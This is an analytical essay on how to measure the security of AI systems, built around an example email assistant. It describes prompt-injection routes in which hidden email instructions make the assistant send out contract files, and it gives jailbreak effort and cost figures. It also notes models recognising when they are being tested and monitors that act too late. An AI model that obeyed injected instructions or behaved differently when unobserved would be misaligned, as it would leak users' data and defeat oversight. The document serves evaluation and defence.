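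The method of Duddu and colleagues is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting the result. Six factors in their lists affect both adversarial training and membership inference. By their rule, four of these predict that adversarial training will make membership inference harder, and two predict the opposite. Experiments mostly found that membership inference became easier. To predict this correctly, an analyst has to know that the most important factor is how differently the model treats training records and other records. Duddu and colleagues recommend using expert knowledge in such cases.

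Duddu and colleagues report that their method agrees with most published results, but they developed it from the same literature. They also tested its predictions for two combinations of defences and risks that nobody had studied, and both were correct, which is stronger evidence. They chose these two partly because they already had the necessary software. Of the 56 combinations in the review, they list 14 as unexplored.

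A developer who makes the spam filter more robust should therefore repeat the membership and extraction tests on the new model. The old results may no longer hold, and higher robust accuracy does not show whether the new filter reveals more about its training emails.

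## Can any single number measure the security of an AI system?

A buyer judging an email assistant would have to read test results on injections, leaked training data, permissions and much else, and would probably prefer a single grade. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, describes a service that offers this, RiskRubric.ai, which grades more than 40 AI models from A to F. It rates each model in six areas, using over 1,000 prompts that test reliability, more than 200 adversarial prompts and a review of the developer's documentation.

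Any single grade depends on how heavily it weights each kind of failure. Suppose prompt injections succeed 2% of the time against assistant A and 6% against assistant B, while an attacker's advantage in membership inference is 30% against A and 5% against B. A law firm with valuable files and no records in the training data should prefer A, but a hospital whose patients' records helped train both models should prefer B. A single ranking will mislead one of them. A model's grade also doesn't cover the software and permissions of the product built on it.

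### Security as a negative goal

A buyer who feared only one kind of attack would not need to weight different attacks, but a score for that one kind would still be hard to interpret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls robustness a negative goal, because a defence is effective only if no attack gets past it. A failed attack is evidence only that the defence works against that attack and perhaps others like it.

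Random testing adds little. In the paper's example, a system fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. An attacker who searches deliberately may still find the failing input, so the tester has to search too, and the result then depends on how good that search was.

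The claim also needs a threat model. Without one, according to the same paper, the claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute, because the designer and the critic can each decide afterwards which attacks count.

### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security. Refuting it would require finding a system that lacks the measure and will never be breached, but nobody can identify such a system, because a breach may still come. The claim that a measure is sufficient can be refuted by one breach of a system that has it.

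| Claim about the email assistant | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| No outsider's email can make it send out the contract files | One email that does |
| It cannot be secure unless its attack success rate is below 1% | None, because nobody can point to a secure assistant with a higher rate |
| When an injected email makes it try to send a file, asking the worker first reduces the number of files lost | A trial in which the number stays the same |

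Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, warns that lists of security measures grow and seldom shrink, because a new attack is a reason to add a measure but no observation is a reason to remove one. His main example is the advice to make passwords long and complex, use a different one for every account and change them regularly. He found no organisation that supported its advice with testable claims or evidence of better outcomes. Someone with 100 accounts and a different password for each, at a moderate strength of 40 bits, would have to remember as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. Herley used a six-letter password at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, but this doesn't prove that the advice is wrong or that his account is safe.

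Claiming only that a measure improves security does not solve the problem. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks, so equal outcomes do not show that lifeboats are useless. If an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a countermeasure works. Herley recommends stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference, as the last row of the table does. In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), he advises managers to describe in advance what evidence would convince them they are wrong.

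Defining security as whatever a test measures would also allow a single number, but it would leave out attacks the test doesn't cover. A cracking tool can show that one password withstands more guesses than another, but a thief who records the owner's keystrokes doesn't need to guess. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* describes this mistake in research on encryption keys derived from biological data. Some designers had presented passing a set of randomness tests as evidence of cryptographic strength, but a sequence can look random and still be reproduced by an attacker who knows how it was made. The review examined 24 security claims from 12 studies and found 14 unsupported, ten partly supported and none fully supported.

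An attack success rate can mislead in the same way. It is a sound measure of how often certain attacks worked, but people may treat it as the chance that the contract files will leak.

### The Berryville report

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) makes a similar case from the history of software engineering. The institute, which the software security specialist Gary McGraw co-founded, dismisses today's security benchmarks as "Halloween costumes in a security theater". It argues that publishing a benchmark often contaminates it and that benchmarks tend to measure narrow performance instead of real ability. It cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could give near-perfect scores to a system that had not completed any tasks.

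The Berkeley finding is about tests of what agents can do, so it applies to security tests only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, since an agent that does nothing also gets a perfect security score, with an attack success rate of zero. Quinn's *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks* reports more direct evidence. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities examined over 440 AI safety benchmarks and found that most had vague definitions and weak analytical foundations.

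But flaws in existing benchmarks don't prove that a good one is impossible. The institute argues that it is impossible because security is an emergent property, one that arises from how all the parts of a system work together. The vLLM flaws support this view, since even a perfect test of the model would have missed them.

The institute compares AI security in 2026 to software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on penetration testing (hiring people to break in) and buffer overflows (in which a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it). Software engineers later began to analyse source code and the design of whole systems. Most security people now talk about red teaming and prompt injection, and the institute expects AI security to develop in a similar way to software security.

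AI vulnerabilities may be harder to fix than the comparison implies. A programmer can often remove a buffer overflow by checking the length of the input, but nobody has a comparable fix for a model that processes instructions and data as a single sequence of text. The comparison is more persuasive as a warning that the attacks people discuss most may be a small part of the problem.

The institute also distinguishes an AI system's skill at security tasks from its own security. McGraw makes the same point in an interview with Goldman (2026), in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that existing benchmarks measure whether AI can find or exploit vulnerabilities, and that CyberGym, for example, tests agents on more than 1,500 realistic tasks. A model with a high score could help a bank's engineers find flaws and still obey an instruction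 that an attacker has hidden in the code it is checking. If an attacker took control of the model, its skill would make it more dangerous.

### Do security practices measure security any better?

For now, the institute recommends good assurance processes and cleaner "WHAT piles", McGraw's name for the data a model learns from. He told Dark Reading that developers don't know how a trained model works, so they should at least find out where its data came from. For measurement, the institute looks to process-based standards such as the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM).

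BSIMM is a survey of what organisations do to make their software secure. McGraw, Chess and Migues explain in *The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* that they built it from data on nine large software security programmes. A firm can use it to compare its practices with those of others, but McGraw stresses in *BSIMM* that it is not a how-to guide. He worked on it for about ten years, so the institute's example of a good approach is partly his own work, although another company, Black Duck, now runs it.

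A count of practices does not measure outcomes either. A firm could train its programmers, review its designs and keep careful records, and still lose the contract files through a flaw that these practices missed. Popularity is also poor evidence that a practice works. A survey of password rules when Herley was writing would probably have found many firms requiring complex passwords and regular changes. A firm that copied them would have scored well for following advice that nobody had tested.

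Herley's criticism doesn't apply to a survey that only describes what firms do, because anyone can check the description. The problem arises when a buyer infers that a firm with more practices is more secure. To test that inference, researchers would have to compare breaches at firms with and without a practice, under conditions where the practice should matter. The history of software security isn't enough evidence on its own, because it shows only that engineers changed what they measured, not that the newer measures predicted breaches better.

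A buyer can still learn some things from practices that a robustness score cannot show, such as whether anyone reviews changes to the assistant's permissions or could replace stolen keys quickly. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* suggests a way to connect these facts to outcomes. In an assurance case, the developer makes a specific claim, gives evidence and explains how the evidence supports the claim. For example, the developer could cite monthly permission reviews as evidence that the assistant cannot send mail to unknown addresses, and a buyer could also ask for a test of that claim.

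The institute thinks that the kind of measurement BSIMM does will "probably" work for AI, but adds that AI will still have no security meter. The objection therefore applies more to a buyer who would replace an attack success rate with a BSIMM score than to the institute's main argument.

### Vassilev's theorem about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and other controls meant to stop a model from giving forbidden answers. Apostol Vassilev, lead author on NIST's taxonomy of attacks, wrote the proof. If it is right, no developer could truthfully claim that a model is completely robust to jailbreaks, whatever the model's score.

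*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) treats a prompt as a string of characters and assumes that a policy determines which prompts are forbidden. It treats a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The first version of the theorem assumes that prompts can be any length and that the system has unlimited computing power. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless opening sentence to any forbidden prompt makes a longer forbidden prompt.

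The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem published by Gregory Chaitin in 1974:

1. Choose a large number n. For a forbidden prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. Only a finite number of programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
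4. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number for everything else. For large n, it is much shorter than n bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and the statement about x would be false. The checker can therefore never accept a proof of the statement for any x, even though the statement is often true.

The theorem does not establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The truth that the checker cannot prove is about the length of the shortest program that could produce the prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. A filter that blocks every prompt is finite and cannot be evaded, yet the proof's five steps apply to it unchanged. To rule out robust guardrails, the proof would need a further assumption, for example that the system must answer legitimate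 requests.

Another difficulty is that the search in the third step, as written, requires a way to tell which prompts are forbidden. A program that could do this for every prompt would already be a perfect guardrail.

The second version of the theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. Vassilev assumes that the system has every program that can output strings up to that length. If the programs of n bits or fewer can produce every forbidden prompt, the statement in the first step is false for every such prompt, and he counts the theorem as satisfied because no checker can prove a false statement. But then there is no unprovable truth about these prompts, so the theorem does not show a gap in the guardrails. If those programs cannot produce every forbidden prompt, he repeats the earlier proof, which has the same difficulties as before.

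When the number of possible prompts is finite, a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect guardrail, but it would be impossible to build. Even with only 26 letters and the space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of exactly 100 characters. Vassilev also says that no organisation has the resources to test every prompt a modern model accepts.

His discussion of ambiguity is more convincing than the theorem. A historian, a student or a thief could ask how people break the encryption that banks use. If the right response depends on who is asking, a filter that sees only the text will sometimes be wrong. The experiments in which Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences also suggest that his conclusion holds for the useful systems developers have built so far.

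His advice doesn't depend on the theorem either. He recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails as attacks are discovered, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford, though he does not expect this to stop every attack.

### The attacker's cost as a measure

The cost of a successful attack may be the best candidate for a single number, because an owner can compare it with what the attacker stands to gain. *Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, describes a similar attempt by Olafson and Jonsson of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They hypothesized that a more secure system takes more effort to break into, and had students attack a system. The breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of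 four hours. If the time to each breach followed that distribution, about 14% of breaches would take more than eight hours.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applies the idea to language models. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

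Like robust accuracy, a measured cost is an upper bound, in this case on what an attack would cost. If testers need $5,000 to find a jailbreak, someone else may find one for $50, and the price may fall to almost nothing once somebody publishes the method. The figure also covers only one goal and leaves out other routes, such as a stolen password. A low cost is much easier to interpret. If a rival would pay $50,000 for the files and a tester steals them for $200, the owner knows the assistant needs more protection.

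### What proofs and narrow tests can establish

Some claims about security can be justified despite the limits of testing. Herley accepts proofs that a method is sufficient under stated assumptions, such as the proof for Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a way for two computers to agree on a secret key. That proof assumes that a certain calculation is too hard for attackers, so a successful attack would show that the assumption was false. Certificates of robustness for image classifiers give the same kind of conditional guarantee.

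A proof can be useful even when attackers can go outside its model. NIST's 1999 *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* discusses a cipher called DFC, whose designers had proved that one component protected it against some attacks under a certain mathematical model. Other researchers then attacked reduced versions of the cipher with methods outside that model. The designers conceded that such a cipher has to be secure even without the component, but maintained that the component gave extra protection. Their position is sensible because a proof that rules out some attacks lets testers concentrate on the rest.

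Necessary conditions are also worth testing, despite Herley's argument that no observation can refute them. Some follow logically from the threat model. For example, if an attacker may send the spam filter any picture, a secure filter must resist tiny changes. Herley's criticism applies to the assumption about what the attacker can do. If attackers never learn enough about the filter to find the right tiny change, money spent improving its resistance may be wasted, and no breach will reveal the waste. A tester can avoid this problem by attacking the real product with only the access an outsider has.

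In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) defend narrow measures as a way to make progress. They blame much of the wasted effort in image research on defence designers who pursued better benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation. Later researchers broke most of the new defences that relied on rules of thumb, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out.

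Schwinn and colleagues think that research on language models may repeat this history under worse conditions. Some benchmarks combine very different harms in one score. A benchmark may count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never tried to prevent it. Their models then get a lower robustness score because of a design choice, even if attacks don't change how the models behave. When the judge is a company's private model, the company may change it, and later researchers then cannot repeat the test.

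Image researchers can check a test by running an attack with no limit on how much it can change the image; if the attack fails, the test is faulty. This check does not work for language models. Schwinn and colleagues observed in February 2025 that even unrestricted attacks on language models often failed without considerable human effort, so a failed attack could mean that the test was faulty, the attack was poor or the model was robust.

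They recommend measuring each kind of harm separately, working on open models that anyone can test, and sharing benchmarks and leaderboards. Not every study needs to address the whole problem. They also promise to review their own arguments a year or more after publication and invite critics to take part. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to support this approach, and argues that security claims should improve as people find counterexamples to them.

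This is a good reason to reject the Berryville institute's sweeping statement that benchmarks don't work. CAISI could show how much its new attacks improved on the old ones only because both were tested on the same benchmark. But Schwinn and colleagues propose measures for research, and they do not claim that a buyer can add up the results of several narrow tests to find out how secure a product is.

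### When developers optimise for the score

A narrow score can stop being useful once developers try to improve it, even if they only select the best-scoring version honestly. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of the email assistant, all with a true attack success rate of 10%, and tests each on its own random sample of 100 goals. By chance alone, the lowest measured rate will be about 5% on average. If the developer publishes that figure, it will be about half the true rate. Testing the chosen version on new goals would give a rate of about 10%.

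Training on a published test can create a much larger gap, because the model may learn to recognise the wording of the benchmark's attacks without becoming harder to attack in other ways. A defence can also improve its score by obstructing the tester, as gradient masking does.

Improving the score may also harm something it does not measure, as heavy ℓ∞ training did in the study by Kang and colleagues. A developer could reduce an assistant's jailbreak rate by making it refuse more legitimate requests, or spend the year's security budget on defending against injections and leave the server unpatched. Attackers can read the published scores and choose an attack that the test does not cover.

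Improvement on a benchmark is still useful, because developers who reduce the success rate of published attacks have at least made copying those attacks less useful to attackers. To find out how much of the improvement extends beyond the published set, a tester can keep some goals and attacks secret and use them only after the developer has finished. If the success rate is 2% on the published set and 15% on a secret set of similar difficulty, most of the apparent security depends on the attacker using the published set.

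## What does a wider security evaluation examine?

The firm that buys the email assistant wants to know whether it will lose its contract files. An attack success rate gives only part of the answer, even when the testers keep their attacks secret. A wider evaluation starts from the losses the firm fears and tests each way an attacker could cause them. It then checks how quickly the firm would notice an attack, limit the damage and recover.

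### Starting from the loss

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to begin with the harm an attack could cause and work backwards to the paths an attacker might take. In one of their examples, a scammer emails hidden instructions to an assistant that summarises messages, and the assistant puts a malicious link in its summary. The harm depends on what happens when the user clicks the link, which might install malware or steal data.

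The evaluators of our assistant might begin with three possible losses: a competitor obtains the contract files, a customer pays a false invoice sent from the worker's address, or the assistant stops working for a day. They would then ask who could cause each one and how.

| Loss | Route | Test | Evidence from the usual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract files | A stranger's email contains hidden instructions | Skilled attackers write to a copy of the deployed assistant | Attack success rate, if the test includes the inbox and tools |
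| Contract files | A thief signs in as the worker | Testers misuse a trial account | None |
| False invoice | A phishing picture gets past the filter and the worker gives away a password | Testers send pictures with both slight and obvious alterations | Robust accuracy, for slight alterations only |
| A day's work | Incoming messages set the assistant long, pointless tasks | Testers measure delays while sending such messages | Attack success rate, if the judge counts delays |

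Evaluators can postpone testing some attack routes. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a small model may be unable to read instructions encoded in a format such as base64, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste effort. If the seller later installs a larger model, the evaluators should add that test.

### One route, several steps

Each route has several steps, and a robustness score usually measures only one of them. For a stranger to steal the contract files, the email must get past the filter, the assistant must follow its instructions, the permissions must allow the files to leave, and the transfer must finish before anyone stops it.

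Suppose separate tests give these four steps probabilities of 10%, 5%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying them gives about 0.2%, or one theft in 440 emails. But the 5% comes from a test that sent every hostile email straight to the assistant, including crude ones that the filter would have blocked. If the assistant obeys 40% of the emails that get past the filter, the true figure is 1.8%, or one theft in 56. The 5% and the 40% can both be correct, because the emails that look most like ordinary business may be the best at fooling both the filter and the assistant.

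The product is valid only if testers measure each step on attacks that got past the earlier steps. The simplest way to do this is to attack the complete system.

### Testing the deployed system

The evaluators set up a copy of the assistant with the same model version, system prompt, tools and permissions that the firm will use. They give it fake contracts and let the attackers change their methods as they learn what works.

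Developers' own tests often cover a different set of system components. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives jailbreak results for the model without the classifiers that help protect the public product, and OpenAI states that these results measure only one layer of its defences. In a separate prompt injection test, OpenAI and Gray Swan used a version with safeguards on.

Even a change to a model's standing instructions can alter the results. OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. It recorded how often the models caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments. It then repeated the test after giving the models a policy on when to pause and ask for the user's approval.

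| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped the older model much more than the newer one, and it did not measurably reduce Astra's data leaks. It is also only text given to the model, so the model can fail to follow it, or an attacker might cause it to fail. If the mail software does not send a file until the worker clicks a button, the protection no longer depends on the model following the policy. The evaluators should try to defeat both protections and check whether workers read the requests before clicking.

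The copy must also look real. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test can miss dangerous behaviour. The assistant in Irarrázaval's public experiment became suspicious that it was being tested. A mailbox with years of routine correspondence and an occasional attack would be a better test than one full of attacks.

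### Detection, containment and recovery

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that anyone who gives a language model untrusted input must assume the model can produce any output, including private information from that input. Evaluators therefore have to find out what would happen if the model obeyed an attacker.

To test detection, evaluators can plant a fake contract that nobody has a reason to send and make the assistant send it to an outside account. They then record how long the firm takes to notice, to cut off the assistant's access and to return to normal work. They should also run the test at night and at weekends.

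Detection can reduce the danger even if each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that the firm detects a failed attempt and permanently blocks the attacker. If the attacker keeps trying until one of these happens, the chance of eventual success is

p/(p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p = 5%) and the firm detects none of them, the attacker will eventually succeed. If the firm detects 10% of failed attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 34%, and if it detects half of them, to about 10%. The success rate per attempt is 5% in all three cases. An attacker who can open another email account avoids most of this protection, so the testers should try that as well.

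A monitor may detect an attack too late. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra runs while the agent works and can pause a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the pause. For some API requests, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation automatically. A seller who built the assistant on such requests would need another way to stop it.

A recent test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an idea of how long defenders have to respond to an attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with strong defences and no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research part of the network in a median of 15.4 hours. If a firm's security staff leave at 6 pm on Friday and return at 9 am on Monday, they are away for 63 hours, about four times as long.

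The simulation had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff or incident response, so it cannot show whether staff would have stopped the attack. AISI had also disabled the model's safeguards, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended.

Containment limits what an attacker can reach. Bullwinkel and colleagues found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a program for processing video, in one AI product. An attacker could have used a malicious video file to reach the service's internal resources. The product's developers updated FFmpeg to fix the flaw. They also moved it to an isolated environment without network access, which should limit the harm if another flaw is found.

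The firm needs to rehearse recovery separately, although recovery cannot undo a leak, such as a competitor copying a contract. The firm has to replace the assistant's credentials, work out which messages and files the assistant sent, and warn the people affected. It must also find the hostile email and anything the assistant wrote to its memory after reading that email, because a restarted assistant could read the same instructions again.

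### Measuring the attacker's effort

Evaluators usually measure effort in expert time, queries or money. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records the expert time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different malicious requests. The team attacked the safeguards of two leading models, released six months apart, to get help with biological misuse. It broke the first model's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second model's took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

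Both attacks worked about equally well once the team had found them. An attack success rate measured afterwards would have made the two models look alike, so the roughly fortyfold difference in effort is important additional information. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

The seven hours is not a general estimate of a model's security, because biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. A speaker from AISI's red team says in *State of Jailbreaks* that other kinds of request can take closer to ten minutes, and that jailbreaking the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. None of these times measures how long a stranger would need to inject instructions into the email assistant.

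They also omit several things that affect a real attacker:

- Skill. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.
- Access. OpenAI describes a collaboration in which it gave AISI unreleased safeguard prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its monitoring models. An outsider without this help might need more time.
- Reuse. If an expert charges $200 an hour, seven hours cost $1,400. If 100 people then share the jailbreak, the cost is $14 each.
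- Usefulness. A model may comply with a request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice cannot use.

Queries are easier to count, but ten careful queries can take more work than 10,000 automatic ones, as the phishing contest showed. An attack's cost in money can combine labour, queries and computing in one figure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not reliably break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests therefore set no upper limit on the cost of breaking the second pair.

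The amount of computing a developer uses to search for attacks is harder to interpret. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor, or about 80 years on a single one, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This shows that OpenAI searched hard, but an attacker who thinks of something the search missed may need very little computing power.

Estimates of effort can also quickly become outdated. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy network. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved it at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it for $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or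 earlier as outdated.

The $168 is only the cost of running the model. A criminal using the public version would also have to get past its safeguards, and AISI did not include that cost.

### Measuring the damage

A low success rate can accompany a high loss. If each success causes a separate loss, then

expected loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success.

The figures in this table are invented.

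| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Success rate | 5% | 20% |
| Successful attacks | 50 | 200 |
| Loss per success | $10,000 | $50 |
| Expected loss | $500,000 | $10,000 |

Assistant B fails four times as often as Assistant A but costs its owner one fiftieth as much. This could be because A can send contracts, while B can only reveal the time of a meeting. The calculation would overstate the loss from A if attackers kept stealing the same contract, since a second copy adds little harm.

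The formula also uses a fixed success rate, but an attacker who adapts will repeat whatever works. Suppose the attacker tries different messages against A and the first success comes after 20 attempts, the average for a 5% rate. If that message works 90% of the time on other workers' assistants, the remaining 980 attempts will produce about 882 more successes. The expected loss rises from $500,000 to about $8.8 million. The measured 5% was accurate for a varied collection of attacks, but it no longer applied once the attacker began repeating the one that worked.

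A tester can estimate this risk by running the best attack again on new accounts. The report should give that attack's success rate as well as the average. How long the higher rate lasts depends on how soon the defender notices and blocks the message, which is another reason to time the defender's response.

Narrower permissions can reduce the loss without making the model harder to fool. Suppose the firm changes assistant A so that it can open only files attached to the current conversation and send them only to people already in it. If this lowers the average loss per success from $10,000 to $500, the expected loss from the original 1,000 attempts falls from $500,000 to $25,000. The attack success rate remains 5% if the judge counts every time the model tries to follow the attacker's instructions. If the judge counts only files that reach the attacker, the rate will fall too. A seller should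 say which rule the judge used, because a buyer could otherwise think the model had become harder to fool when only its permissions had changed.

A wider evaluation also examines whether an attack is profitable. If a stolen contract is worth $2,000 to a competitor and 5% of attempts succeed, each attempt is worth $100 on average. An attacker who spends $1 per attempt therefore makes an average profit of $99. The defender could reduce that profit by making attempts more expensive, lowering the success rate or leaving less to steal.

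The harm from jailbreaks is harder to price because the victims may have no connection with the developer. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can discover it. The scores produce a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

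In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe at that time, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A success rate would not record this difference, because the model does the same thing in both cases.

The scale depends on human judgment at several points, so two reviewers may disagree about what counts as a large gain. With a shared standard, they would at least be answering the same questions. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released the first version of a common framework for rating such jailbreaks.

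### What the EU, ETSI and NIST ask for

Official requirements cover more than robustness scores, but they leave much of the measurement to developers. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It treats robustness mainly as resistance to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Adversarial examples appear in the separate paragraph on cybersecurity, alongside data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. A company could therefore meet the Act's robustness requirement without meeting its cybersecurity requirement.

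These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary email assistant would probably fall outside both groups, though one that ranks job applications might not.

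ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to disposal. Developers must test a system's security before release, and the organisations that operate it must test it before deployment. The standard also calls for incident and recovery plans, and for new security tests after a major update. It is closer than Article 15 to the evaluation of the email assistant because it covers the organisation's response as well as the system.

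NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations evaluate and document security and resilience. A 2024 companion document, the Generative AI Profile, suggests red teaming against attacks such as prompt injection, poisoning, membership inference and model extraction. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework includes detection, response and recovery.

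| Text | Does it name adversarial testing? | Numerical robustness threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No, but it names adversarial examples as a threat | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, on general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | It requires security testing in broader terms | None |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Yes, as red teaming | None |

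The lack of a threshold is defensible. A legal limit of 1% on the attack success rate would reward companies for choosing weak attacks, a small attempt budget or a lenient judge, unless the law fixed all three, and fixed attacks would become outdated. But without a threshold, two companies can both comply even if one has tested its product much harder, so a buyer still needs to see the results.

### The cost of a wider evaluation

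A thorough evaluation takes a lot of work and computation. Engadget reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with help from a private security company. For Astra, OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on one measured portion of its automated red teaming, excluding the attacking models' computation. It also had four outside organisations look for jailbreaks.

Most buyers cannot afford a similar evaluation, but they do not need to repeat all of it. The seller can test the model and the shared software once and give buyers the results. Each buyer then tests what differs in its own office, such as permissions, accounts, alarms and staff procedures. Sending one fake contract out of the building and timing the response might take a day.

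Wider evaluations also depend on people's judgement about which losses matter, which routes to test and when to stop. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models can reliably classify simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. For those they had to ask experts, who cost more and may disagree.

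Results also depend on who does the testing. None of the four organisations that OpenAI hired found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The company's own searches did find new techniques that got Astra to help develop exploits, and it then added protections against them. Before those changes, a buyer who had seen only the outside testers' results would have overestimated the model's security.

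Estimates of loss are often little better than guesses. If the firm expects between ten and 1,000 attempts, a 5% success rate, and a loss of between $1,000 and $50,000 per success, its expected loss is anywhere from $500 to $2.5 million. That range is too wide to set a budget, but it may still support a decision, because permissions that cut the loss per success by 95% would cut both ends of the range by 95%. If changing the permissions takes an afternoon and does not interfere with the worker's tasks, the firm can do it without knowing how many attacks to expect.

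Wider security evaluations by two different teams are much harder to compare than two results from one benchmark, because the teams may have been concerned about different losses.

### What a published score should state

A score is useful in a wider evaluation only if readers know how the testers produced it. The table uses invented results to show what a seller of the email assistant might publish.

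| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider who can send email, cannot sign in, and wants the assistant to send a contract to an outside address |
| Budget | Four skilled attackers for five days each, with any wording allowed; for altered images, the norm and ε |
| Attempts | 20 per scenario, with attackers free to adapt after each one |
| Judge | A program that checks whether the file arrived, with a person reviewing every success |
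| Result and uncertainty | Success in 6 of 120 scenarios, or 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11% |
| System version | The model, system prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards in use on the test date |
| Untested routes | Stolen passwords, altered software updates, backdoors and mistakes without an attacker |

The confidence interval does not cover errors by the judge or attacks that nobody tried.

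Recent results show why this much detail is necessary. The attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol with 15 attempts is 20.0% in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 but 27.0% in OpenAI's card for Astra. OpenAI used a different and larger Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,810 attacks, so the two figures do not contradict each other. OpenAI also warns that its figures for earlier models may come from versions later than those first released.

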